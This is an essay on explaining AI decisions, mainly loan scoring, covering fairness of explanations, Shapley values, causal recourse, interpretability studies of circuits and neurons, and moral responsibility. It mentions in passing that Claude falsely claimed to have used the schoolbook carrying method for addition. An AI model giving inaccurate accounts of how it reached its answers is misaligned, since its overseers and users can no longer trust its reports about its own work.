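contribution of an input = original gap − average gap after shuffling

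They measure the gap by comparing how often the model's positive predictions are correct in each group, but the method also works with refusal rates. If the lender shuffles recent moves, about 40% of each group will be recorded as having moved, and the model will refuse about 10% of each, so the gap falls from 10 percentage points to zero. Shuffling missed payments leaves the gap at 10 points, because missed payments were equally common in both groups. The recent move accounts for the whole gap, so the lender knows which input to reconsider.

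Explanations can also reveal faults that comparisons between groups would miss. Deck and colleagues mention researchers who use feature attributions to check whether image classifiers rely on relevant features. They cite Anders and colleagues, who call a model that relies on irrelevant cues a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the people around it. The classifier that sorted posts by the word "Posting" had the same fault.

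Suppose the lender's model also took 20 points off every application from one branch because of an accident in the old records. If groups X and Y used that branch equally, comparing them would show nothing wrong. A single explanation that named the branch would expose the penalty, and the affected applicants would have a reasonable complaint whichever group they belonged to.

An explanation is most likely to reveal unfair treatment when the reason it gives is obviously strange. An officer would question a branch code, but a recent move seems sensible for a lender to consider, so its effect on group X could go unnoticed for years.

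*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that post hoc methods with only black-box access to a model cannot reliably certify it as fair. The owner of a discriminatory model can also present a harmless-looking explanation of it.

Explanations can be better for one group than for another. If the lender told applicants with a stable income that it refuses anyone who has missed a payment, the explanation would be wrong for the 100 people in group X and the 200 in group Y who had missed a payment but hadn't moved. Group Y, which the model refuses less often, would receive the less accurate explanation.

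### What people do with the explanations

Even if an explanation contains a clue to unfairness, the person making the decision has to notice it and respond well. Goyal and colleagues tested this with 350 people who judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers built models that were biased against women, predicting on-time repayment for 60% of the men shown and 40% of the women. Some participants saw a model that used gender directly, while others saw one that used the applicant's university, which could be a women's college.

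Explanations helped people recognise the bias when the model used gender but not when it used the university. In both cases, people who saw explanations approved fewer women than people who saw only the predictions. Some adopted the model's bias against women's colleges, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Following the bias also made people more accurate, presumably because the researchers had arranged the data so that women more often repaid late.

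The researchers then told participants that the model failed the 80% rule, and told some of them which colleges were associated with women. Among people who had explanations of the university model, this made decisions more equal. One participant who didn't have the list of colleges suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to find discrimination in the charts. Another, told about the bias, replied that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". People who received both explanations and warnings were better at recognising bias than those who received neither, but did not make significantly more equal decisions. In every condition, though, people working with the model were fairer than the model alone.

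Explanations can also narrow a gap without helping anyone find errors. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 600 people read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same AI recommendations, which followed stereotypes in mislabeling some female professors as teachers and some male teachers as professors. One group saw highlighted words connected with gender, such as "husband", another saw highlighted words connected with the job, such as "faculty", and a third saw no highlighting.

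Accuracy was between 57% and 60% in all three groups, with no significant difference. Without highlighting, participants mistook female professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than they did male professors. Highlighting the gendered words cut this gap to 9.7 points, while highlighting the job-related words widened it. The gap shrank because people who saw the gendered words were more willing to reject stereotypical recommendations, whether or not those were correct, so they mistook fewer female professors for teachers but more male professors. Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, reports that they overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw the job-related words.

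If explanations of single decisions give people the wrong information, showing them the model's bias between groups might work better. Daish and colleagues tried this with 48 people who made parole decisions about partly synthetic candidates. Each participant judged 8 cases alone, 16 with AI advice, and 32 with advice and a chart of the model's racial bias. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points when judging alone to 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with both advice and the chart.

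The result may depend on the number of cases. With four candidates of each race, one lucky guess changes the accuracy for that race by 25 points, compared with about 6 points when there are sixteen. An unbiased person who was right 60% of the time, roughly the average in the study, would show gaps in accuracy between races of about 27, 19 and 14 points by chance as the number of candidates rose. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation and concluded that the unequal numbers had not distorted their results, but this arithmetic suggests that chance could account for the whole decline. The charts also showed randomly generated figures rather than the bias of a real model. The idea still deserves a test with equal numbers of cases.

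### Whether people feel fairly treated

In the study of professors and teachers, participants rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 when they saw job-related words and 2.54 when they saw gendered ones, although its recommendations were identical. They were judging the reasons they saw, which did not show how often the model was wrong about women. This result fits a hypothesis in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) that people judge fairness mainly by their own understanding of how a system works and which features it uses.

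That understanding may be incomplete, and people can care more about the decision than the reasons for it. Deck and colleagues describe research by Shulner-Tal and colleagues in which people tended to consider unfavourable decisions unfair whatever explanation they received. In other research that Deck and colleagues cite, explanations raised fairness ratings even when the scenario presented the model as unfair. Explanations do seem to help people feel adequately informed. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) also reports that explanations narrow the gap between how fair people consider automated and human decisions.

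This benefits an institution that wants fewer complaints, whether or not its model is fair. Deck and colleagues argue that the aim should usually be for people to consider a system fair if and only if it is. A letter about a missed payment and a recent move doesn't let an applicant from group X judge whether the system is fair, because she would also need the refusal rates.

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) argues that explanations for affected people mainly strengthen the decision maker's authority. Having to write down reasons can make a judge decide more slowly and carefully, but having to send an explanation letter doesn't change how a model calculates a score. It can still influence the people who choose the model. A lender that expects to send thousands of letters citing applicants' recent moves has a reason to consider beforehand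 whether it wants to defend using that input.

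## Explaining the model and explaining causes in the world

"Why did my move count against me?" can be a question about several different causes. The applicant may want to know how much the record of her move changed her score. An engineer may want to know which steps inside a large network turned that record into a score. Both may also wonder whether moving house makes people less likely to repay. A lender defending its use of recent moves will probably say that people who have just moved default more often. That may be true of its records, but it is a claim about borrowers, and explaining the model cannot establish it.

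### Interventions on a file and on a life

The philosopher James Woodward's *interventionist* account of causal explanation applies to all of these questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) summarises it as the view that C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. An intervention is a manipulation that can affect E only through C. Randomised experiments are the standard example. If a coin toss decides which patients get a drug, their age or wealth cannot systematically determine who is treated.

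A causal explanation combines a generalisation of this kind with the facts of the case. It has to imply both what happened and how the outcome would have differed if the facts had been different. The second requirement excludes irrelevant facts. A man who takes birth control pills doesn't get pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, because he wouldn't have got pregnant without them either. A generalisation may hold only within limits. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, until it breaks.

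By this standard, the lender's formula explains its scores very well. Anyone can change "missed payment" from 1 to 0 in the refused applicant's file, leave the other entries alone, run the model again and see the score rise from 10 to 50. Scientists can rarely change one factor so cleanly. But this changes only the file, so it shows nothing about how missing a payment affects a person's finances.

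A factor can explain the model's decision without affecting the outcome in the world at all. Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers, 200 of whom had recently divorced. Divorce made many of them move and left them short of money, but the divorces aren't in the records.

| | Borrowers | Moved recently | Default rate if they moved | Default rate if they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
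| Recently divorced | 200 | 120 | 30% | 30% |
| Everyone else | 800 | 80 | 5% | 5% |
| All borrowers | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 7.5% |

Suppose moving has no effect on whether borrowers default, whether or not they are divorced. Recent movers still default far more often overall, because most of them are divorced and divorced borrowers default more often. A model trained on these records predicts better if it lowers the scores of recent movers, and a faithful explanation will show that it does. If the lender concluded that moving causes defaults and paid its borrowers to stay where they were, it would have just as many defaults as before. To find this out in advance, the lender would need an experiment or data about divorce, and the model contains neither.

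### True to the model or true to the data

Even someone who wants to explain only the model has to decide how to treat facts that always occur together. Suppose a model's output is −40·M, where M is 1 if an applicant has missed a payment and 0 otherwise, and a quarter of applicants have missed one. Their files also record late fees (Z), which the lender charges after every missed payment and never otherwise, so Z always equals M. The model doesn't use Z. For an applicant with a missed payment, the output is −40, compared with an average of −10. Shapley values have to divide the difference of −30 between M and Z.

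To calculate them, a developer must decide what the model's output is when only some of the facts are known. One way is to set the known facts and draw the others from the whole population, ignoring any link between them. This gives *interventional* Shapley values. The alternative is to draw the others only from people who share the known facts, which gives *observational* values. For a set S of known facts:

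interventional: v(S) = E[f(x) | do(S)]

observational: v(S) = E[f(x) | S]

Here E means the average, and "do" marks facts that someone sets rather than observes.

| Known facts | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −10 | −10 |
| Missed payment only | −40 | −40 |
| Late fee only | −10 | −40 |
| Both | −40 | −40 |
| **Share for the missed payment** | **−30** | **−15** |
| **Share for the late fee** | **0** | **−15** |

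The results differ because of the third row. Setting the late fee to 1 in a file does not change the output. But anyone who *learns* that an applicant paid a late fee can infer that she missed a payment, and therefore that the model gives her −40.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues argued that observational values confuse association with causation, and recommended interventional values for almost every purpose. Aas and colleagues took the opposite view for risk management. They objected that intervening means running the model on cases that never occur, such as a late fee without a missed payment. Nothing in the training data determines what a model should do with such a case.

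Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose. In their first example, about bank lending, they trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's facts by both kinds of value. They then replaced the top-ranked facts with average values, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking, because the observational ranking gave some importance to facts that had little or no effect on the model's prediction.

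Their second example is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients, simulated a response that depended on 40 of them, and trained a model designed to use as few genes as possible. When several genes rise and fall together, such a model may use one that has no effect on the response and leave out one that does. The observational ranking found more of the 40 because it divides credit among genes that carry the same information. A biologist choosing genes to test in the laboratory doesn't care which ones the model used.

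The late fee example shows what being "true to the data" means. A model that computed −20·M − 20·Z would give every real applicant the same output as the first model. Its interventional values would be −15 each instead of −30 and 0, because it works differently, but the observational values would be −15 each for both models. The observational values still aren't evidence about causes. Missed payments and late fees predict default equally well in these records, and no method of averaging the records can show which causes the other. Similarly, the gene ranking gives the biologist a better list of candidates, but she still has to test them.

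An applicant who wants to know what lowered her score needs the interventional values. A regulator looking for proxies might also want the observational ones. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and the observational values attributed part of the model's predictions to body mass index, even though it was not an input. They suggest the same method could reveal a model's dependence on a protected trait, though they admit a simple check of correlations would also work.

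### Advice that ignores side effects

One of the refused applicant's counterfactuals was a stable income and no recent move, which would bring her score to 50 despite the missed payment. Suppose she tries to follow this advice, but the only steady job she can find is in another city. She moves there for the job and reapplies. Her score is now 20, and the lender refuses her again. The advice correctly described a file that the model would approve, but not how she could obtain one.

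*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) attributes this kind of failure to methods that treat facts about a person as if she could change each one independently. In *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera proposed searching for actions instead. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) describes this as a shift from finding the nearest counterfactual to finding the smallest intervention that gets the person a better decision.

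Their method needs a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that give each fact as a function of its causes and of unmeasured background circumstances. To assess an action, the developer keeps the person's background circumstances fixed, sets the facts that the action changes, and uses the equations to update everything those facts affect. The developer then runs the lender's model on the result. The recommendation is the action that leads to approval with the least effort.

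For the refused applicant, the only equation that matters is the one that makes a new job bring a recent move:

| Action | Stable income | Missed payment | Recent move | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job and apply at once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | refuse |
| Stay, and wait until her last move is no longer recent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 | refuse |
| Take the job, and wait until the new move is no longer recent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 | approve |

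The last plan leads to the file described in the counterfactual, but the counterfactual didn't show that she would have to wait. Side effects can also help. If a lender counts savings as well as salary, a better-paid job may raise both, and the applicant may have less to do than a counterfactual suggests.

However, the method requires the full set of true equations, which hardly anyone has. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* describes two alternatives. A developer can average over many possible sets of equations to estimate how likely an action is to work for this applicant, or estimate the action's effect on people similar to her. If seven in ten suitable jobs required a move, the lender could tell her that a new job would probably not get her the loan straight away. This is less encouraging than the counterfactual, but much more useful to someone deciding whether to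 move.

An action that gets the applicant her loan may not make her more likely to repay it. In the records of 1,000 borrowers, divorce caused both the moves and the extra defaults. Suppose all the recent movers learned to wait until their moves stopped counting, and the delay did nothing for their finances. Every applicant would then look like someone who hadn't moved recently, a group in which 7.5% used to default. But 10% of all applicants would default, because the divorced ones would be as short of money as before.

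Once the lender noticed, it would probably retrain its model, and an applicant who had spent a year waiting might find that the wait no longer helped. Advising applicants to get a stable income is better if a stable income really helps people repay, because it should then continue to count in their favour. So a lender that wants its advice to last has to know what causes people to repay, as well as what raises their scores.

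### Intervening inside a network

Unlike the lender's formula, which has no hidden steps, a large network has many. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of these steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes its aim as explaining how a model transforms and combines information from layer to layer, and not only what information the model represents. Researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can set any internal value of a network to anything and let the rest run as usual.

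In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) apply Woodward's account to such experiments. On their theory of *causal abstraction*, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. Matching the algorithm's outputs isn't enough, because quite different algorithms can produce the same outputs.

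Suppose a network gives the same scores as the lender's formula, and a researcher suspects that a certain group of neurons detects the *combination* of a missed payment and a recent move, which lowers the score by a further 20 points. She runs the network on the refused applicant, who has both. Partway through, she replaces those neurons' values with the ones they take for an applicant who has missed a payment but hasn't moved. If she is right, the network should leave out the penalty for the combination but still count each fact separately, giving 60 − 20 − 10 = 30. If the score stays at 10, the neurons don't carry the combination. If it rises to 40, which is the other applicant's score, they probably carry all the information about the move.

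Researchers call this kind of swap an *interchange intervention*. They repeat it with many pairs of inputs and measure how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

Geiger and colleagues describe a test on a puzzle that psychologists use with children and chimpanzees. The network sees two pairs of shapes and has to decide whether they have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. An obvious algorithm is to judge each pair and then compare the judgements. Researchers found that a trained network did implement this algorithm. Each judgement was spread over many neurons instead of having its own, so they had to rotate the space of the neurons' values before they could identify it. A claim that a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on how researchers are allowed to translate between the two.

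Experiments of this kind show that a small part of a network, called a *circuit*, can be enough for a particular task. One much-studied task is completing sentences like "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom passed the salt to" with the right name. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) recount in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that Wang and colleagues found a sparse part of the language model GPT-2 that contributed to this task, and could disable most of the rest with little effect.

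### Many circuits for one task

Such experiments can find many different explanations of what a single network does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough for them to try every possible circuit. It had two layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly. On average, they could interpret each circuit as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates. They also looked for two particular algorithms in the network and found both, with 159 perfect matches in total. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

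These were toy networks, and the researchers accept that large language models may differ. But Chen, Jin and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. After finding one circuit for the task with the names, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both circuits got every sentence right. The first had 1,158 connections and the second 1,289, but they shared only 96. Over twenty searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. The team also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a model will contain several accurate circuits with little overlap.

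Whether the 11 shared connections are an essential core depends partly on what counts as a single task. On their own they were over 90% accurate, and just three connections achieved 86.7%. The full model stayed at least 99.8% accurate when the researchers removed any one of those three, but fell to about 31% when they removed any two. With all three forbidden, the search found no good circuit for the task as a whole, but it did find good ones once the researchers split the sentences into two types by the order of the names.

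But different circuits can implement the same algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were repeating a sequence of words or word fragments. The circuits for rare words looked different from those for common ones. But circuits found with one kind of word also worked on the others, and the connections that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of the performance in all but the smallest model. The researchers concluded that the search had selected more or less arbitrarily among interchangeable parts. Their result is more convincing because they also trained small models that used different components for two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. The result suggests that GPT-2's many circuits may be overlapping descriptions of one redundant computation.

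The same caution applies to groups of neurons. When the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a language model, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tried a similar riddle on smaller models, choosing 12 neurons and testing all 4,096 subsets. In one model, changing four of the 12 was enough to produce "Simba". Across three models and a range of questions, altering the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone.

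Yavuz also found that the kind of intervention matters. When a model had to choose the right capital city, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced its preference for the correct answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect. The neurons apparently supplied a nearly constant signal that was needed for every question. They were necessary, as oxygen was for the Challenger explosion, but they didn't explain why the model gave one answer rather than another.

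The severity of the problem may depend on a model's design. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared six models and found that those using grouped-query attention, a design meant to save computing power, had circuits concentrated in one or two components. These circuits stayed stable across inputs and failed cleanly when the researchers disabled them. Such designs might therefore suit developers who want models they can study.

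### False hypotheses that pass the test

Accepting a false explanation is a bigger problem than having many correct ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers can match practically any network to any algorithm if they may use any translation, however complicated. In one experiment, they achieved a perfect score on the task with the names using language models whose parameters were still random. These models had learned nothing, so the score must have come from the translation.

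Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only simple translations, such as rotations. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple translations can also mislead. A language model represents whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, and it also has an internal direction that makes the next verb plural. It doesn't use the subject's gender to decide whether the verb is plural, since English has no such rule. But a simple translation can link the two, so that swapping the subject's gender makes the model prefer "are" to "is". The experiment then seems to confirm that the model gives women plural verbs.

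The researchers found the same problem with a hypothesis that people actually believe. In the schoolbook method of addition, 27 + 64 requires carrying a one and 18 + 11 does not. If a model uses this method, copying its "carry" signal from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a signal in Meta's Llama 3.1 that passed this kind of test. But when they deleted the part of the model's internal state containing the signal, its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The signal could control the answer, but the model hardly needed it to add. The researchers call this strong evidence rather than proof, because models can sometimes compensate for what is deleted. Claude's claim to have carried the one was also false, and a careless experiment might have seemed to confirm it.

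Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may not matter if several explanations fit, as long as each lets people predict and control the model. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports a wider shift towards "pragmatic interpretability", which judges methods by measurable results rather than by whether they reveal the model's true workings.

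Woodward's account supports this view up to a point. If two explanations correctly answered every question about what would happen if things were different, we would have little reason to prefer one over the other. But researchers test only some interventions, and explanations that agree on those may disagree on others. The schoolbook method correctly predicted the effect of swapping the carry signal, but not the effect of deleting it.

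This matters most when someone wants to change a model. Suppose the lender's engineers find a circuit that detects whether an applicant was born abroad, and they disable it to stop birthplace from affecting the score. If another circuit can detect the same thing, the scores may hardly change.

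## Reasons, justification and responsibility

If the lender's engineers could trace every step from the record of an applicant's recent move to the refusal of her loan, they would know what caused the decision. She could still ask whether moving recently was a good reason to turn her down.

### Causes and reasons

Take an applicant with a stable income and one missed payment, a soldier whom the army has just posted to a new base. The lender's formula gives her 20 points. Without the move she would have scored 50 and got the loan, so a letter telling her "we refused you because you moved recently" would name a true cause. For the move to justify the refusal as well, four more things would have to be true:

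1. She did move recently, and the record isn't a mistake.
2. A move like hers is evidence that a borrower may not repay.
3. The lender is entitled to count that kind of evidence against her.
4. Together with the missed payment, the evidence outweighs the case for lending to her.

A faithful explanation shows how much the move affected the model's output, but it doesn't establish any of the four. The second is doubtful here because she was ordered to move and her pay stayed the same.

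A reason can also justify a refusal without having played any part in the decision. If the soldier had hidden a large debt, that would justify turning her down. But if the lender discovered the debt only afterwards and cited it in the letter, it would be misdescribing how it had decided.

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) uses two terms from philosophy for this difference. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts for or against an action. A *motivating reason* is whatever the person acted on, true or not. Someone who eats spinach because she wrongly believes it is a good source of iron has a motivating reason, but its iron content gives her no normative reason to eat it. The paper extends the second term to AI systems by calling any information that helped determine an output a motivating reason, without implying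 that the system is aware of it. In these terms, the letter gives the soldier the model's motivating reason, and she wants to know whether it is also a normative one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, responsibility depends on the reasons a rational agent would give for a decision, not on its causes. Müller wants the people using a system to be able to explain the decisions they base on it. He asks for justification "to an extent" rather than complete transparency, because we demand very full justifications in court and where safety is at stake, and much less elsewhere. He doesn't expect the AI system to supply the justification, since that would take far more moral autonomy than current systems have. By his standard, a loan officer who tells the soldier that "the system refused you" has given a cause of her decision but no reason for it.

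### Answerability and the responsibility gap

A person is *answerable* for a decision if others can ask her to give her reasons and defend them. Baum and colleagues distinguish this from *accountability*, by which they mean that someone can fittingly be blamed or praised. Both differ from merely having caused something. In their example, a personnel manager, Herbert, rejects a job applicant, April, because she is a black woman. April can demand his reasons, and she can also justly be angry with him.

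If the company replaces Herbert with a fully automated system that ranks April last because of her race and gender, she suffers the same wrong, but no person has excluded her. Baum and colleagues compare her with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster, who has no one to blame. They find it hard to accept that April has no one to blame either, since many people helped to build and install the system that harmed her.

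Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator is held responsible for what a machine does. But nobody can fully predict what a machine that learns will do, so Matthias argued that we cannot fairly hold either of them responsible for it. Society must then either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the gap in responsibility.

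Matthias's argument relies on a view of responsibility that Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, traces to Aristotle, who held that people are responsible for what they do only if they control it and know what they are doing. Aristotle's list of things a person may be ignorant of includes the instrument she is using, and a loan officer who uses an opaque model may be ignorant in this way.

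Someone may be responsible for an output even if nobody could have predicted it. A lender may be unable to say which soldiers its model will misjudge, but it can know that a model trained almost entirely on civilians will misjudge some of them. The lender chose to take that risk and can be asked why. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several philosophers who doubt that there is a responsibility gap, and leaves open whether AI challenges how we allocate responsibility or only causes temporary confusion. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four such gaps, separating the lack of anyone to blame from the lack of anyone who can give an account of what happened. Explanations seem more likely to help with the lack of an account.

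### The argument that explanations close the gap

Baum and colleagues nevertheless argue that explanations can help with blame too. Their argument has six steps:

1. When a high-stakes decision wrongs someone, there should be a person who can properly be held responsible for it.
2. If the decision was fully automated, there is often no such person.
3. So a person should usually make the final decision, with the system only recommending one.
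4. A person is responsible for a decision only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, including the features that make it right or wrong.
5. Without an explanation of the recommendation, she often isn't in that position.
6. So she needs an explanation.

Baum and colleagues support the first step by arguing that people who expect blame take more care, and that justice requires someone who can admit the wrong and make amends. They support the second with the *problem of many hands*, the difficulty of finding a responsible individual when many people contributed to a harm. The developers may also have been unable to foresee the bad output, or may have done nothing wrong because they built the least biased system possible. Baum and colleagues allow exceptions to the third step. A self-driving car may have no time to hand a decision over to a person, and a bad film recommendation matters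 too little.

The fourth step depends on how we describe an action. Someone who flips a light switch and, through a freak fault in the wiring, electrocutes her neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the death. Similarly, if Herbert follows a biased system that he has good grounds to trust, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. He would learn this from an explanation that cited her race. If the explanation cited her university, hobbies and postcode instead, he might at least become suspicious, provided he noticed that the university was historically black.

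They also support the fifth step with an argument about disagreement. Suppose Herbert puts April among the top three candidates and the system does not. The system may be biased, or its ranking may reflect the fact that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation he can't tell which, so choosing between his judgment and the system's would be arbitrary. If he follows the system only when its ranking matches his, they argue, there is no point in having it.

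A simple calculation supports them. Suppose Herbert and the system each judge 70% of candidates correctly and make their mistakes independently.

| | Share of candidates | Herbert's final decision is right |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 58% | 84% of the time |
| They disagree, so he tosses a coin | 42% | 50% of the time |
| All candidates | 100% | 70% of the time |

Herbert is more confident when the system agrees with him, but overall he does no better than he would alone. If the system were right 80% of the time, he would do best by always following it, and the company would gain no accuracy by keeping him. For the two to do better together, Herbert needs a way to know when the system is likely to be wrong. An explanation might provide that, but so might a reliable measure of the system's confidence.

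Baum and colleagues want the explanation to give the system's reasons and the role each one played. In their example, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. Herbert could learn from a counterfactual explanation that the system would have recommended her if there had been no bribe. He still wouldn't know whether the system treated the bribe as a mark against her character or only stopped counting her degree in her favor, and he might accept one of these reasons and reject the other.

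The soldier's recent move also affects her score in two ways. It takes off 10 points directly and another 20 by making her missed payment count for more. An officer who knew only that the soldier would have got the loan without the move couldn't separate these effects. An officer who knew about both might object that the move should make the missed payment count for less, since people who are moving sometimes miss a bill because it went to their old address. The officer can raise this disagreement about reasons only if the explanation shows how the move and the missed payment interact.

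### Why having an explanation doesn't make someone responsible

The argument shows at most that an operator may need an explanation to be responsible, not that having one is enough. Baum and colleagues say that explanations generally make the knowledge condition easier to meet without guaranteeing it. But in the Yale case they go further, concluding that once Herbert knows how the system treated the bribe, he will meet the condition and be morally responsible for his decision.

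An operator can receive a faithful explanation and still not realise what he is doing. If the explanation cites the university that April attended, and Herbert has never heard of it, he learns nothing from the name. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, explanations that cited applicants' universities didn't help people recognise the bias against women. Baum and colleagues accept that someone in this position may not be responsible for discriminating, and suggest that whoever failed to prepare him for the job may then be to blame.

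Knowledge is also only one of Aristotle's two conditions. The other is control, which an explanation may not provide. Suppose a loan officer must process 150 applications in an eight-hour day, a little over three minutes each, and needs her manager's permission to overrule the model. She may see in the explanation that a military posting counted against the soldier and think it unfair, but have neither the time nor the authority to do anything about it.

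Making it easy to find someone to blame also carries a danger. Baum and colleagues say one advantage of keeping a person in the process is that she is an easily detectable candidate for direct responsibility. They mention the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, where the most obvious candidate was the operator who was supposed to intervene in an emergency. But the most obvious candidate isn't necessarily the person who could have done most to prevent the harm. If a lender adds explanations to its software and then blames its officers for every bad refusal, it has moved responsibility to its most junior staff without giving them much more power over the outcome.

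Lacking an explanation doesn't always excuse someone. Müller discusses the runner Oscar Pistorius, who shot his girlfriend through a closed door and said he had taken her for a burglar. The legal judgement depended on both what he believed and what he should have known. Similarly, an officer who signs hundreds of refusals without asking what they are based on may be to blame for her ignorance, especially if explanations were available and she didn't look.

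Coeckelbergh gives another argument for explanations that doesn't depend on finding someone to blame. He points out that people are responsible *to* someone as well as *for* something, and that discussions of AI tend to forget the person affected by a decision, who can rightly ask why it was made. On his view, only human beings can really give reasons, so the people who develop and use a system owe that person an answer, and technical explanations are meant to help them give it.

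This makes the task easier in one respect, because humans don't have to describe everything that contributed to a decision, only what the other person wants and needs to know. But they must be willing and able to imagine what that person might ask, and Coeckelbergh recommends asking people what kinds of explanation they want. When decisions happen too fast for anyone to give reasons in time, as in high-frequency trading, he thinks society should consider whether to allow so much automation.

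This argument is more secure than the one about blame because it holds even if the operator doesn't know about the bias. Ignorance may excuse Herbert from blame for discriminating, but the company still owes April an answer, and having none to give her is itself a failure.

### What the model's logic leaves out

Even a perfect account of how the model turned the soldier's details into a score would leave out decisions people made before she applied.

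Someone chose what the model should predict. A lender's model could predict whether a person will default, which seems the obvious target, or how much profit each customer will bring. A model that predicts profit might favour people who often pay late, because they pay more in fees.

*Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) describes a recruitment tool that Amazon developed using many years of CVs, most of them from men. The tool learned to mark down CVs containing words associated with women. An explanation of one rejection might reveal the word that counted against the applicant, but not why the people who chose the data thought past hiring was a good model for future hiring.

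Someone also chose the threshold. The lender approves scores of 50 or more, which means refusing three of the eight kinds of applicant. With a threshold of 40 it would refuse two, and with 60 it would refuse five, all with the same formula. If profit is all that matters, the lender should approve an applicant whenever

probability of default < gain from a repaid loan ÷ (gain from a repaid loan + loss from a default)

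A lender that gains £1,000 from each repaid loan and loses £9,000 on each default should accept default risks below 10%. If it recovered more of its money and lost only £4,000 on each default, it should accept risks below 20%. An applicant with a 15% risk would get the loan in the second case but not in the first, although neither she nor the model had changed. The refusal would depend partly on the lender's finances, which no feature attribution would show.

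Finally, someone decided to use the model for this purpose. Coeckelbergh notes that software built for one setting often ends up in another, as when police use face recognition developed for medicine. He adds that many people handle the data and code over the years, and that a fault may come from a sensor or the connection between two components. Without records of who did what and when, nobody may be able to find out who is responsible.

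In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) distinguishes three dimensions of responsibility: being the author of an action and liable for it, having a duty of care, and having to justify one's conduct with good reasons. She observes that the debate about AI concentrates on authorship and liability and, to some extent, on justification. Choosing a target, a dataset and a threshold falls largely under the duty of care, and the people who have that duty rarely sign the decision letters.

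### What decision-makers owe the people they decide about

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2021) makes the most developed moral case for such a right. Vredenburgh bases it on an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt one's behaviour to their rules. This interest matters especially in hierarchical institutions that people can't simply choose to leave. She argues that opacity seriously threatens it, and that explanations are necessary to protect it and can do so without imposing too great a burden.

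Vredenburgh holds that people have a right to rule-based explanations, both causal and normative. For the soldier, a causal explanation could be that the lender refuses anyone who has missed a payment and recently moved, which would help her plan, perhaps by waiting a year before reapplying. A normative explanation would say why the lender has that rule, for instance because it takes a recent move as a sign of unsettled finances. She could then reply that the army moved her and her finances are as settled as before. With only the causal explanation, she could follow the rule but would have little to say against it. Stanford University similarly says, in its introduction to an interview with Vredenburgh, that people who get no reasons for a decision have no basis for objecting to it.

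Vaassen also starts from people's need to shape their own lives, but he asks only for causes. Vredenburgh asks for more, including reasons that aren't in the model. The lender's managers have to explain why the lender thinks it acceptable to penalise people for moving, because no analysis of the network will reveal that.

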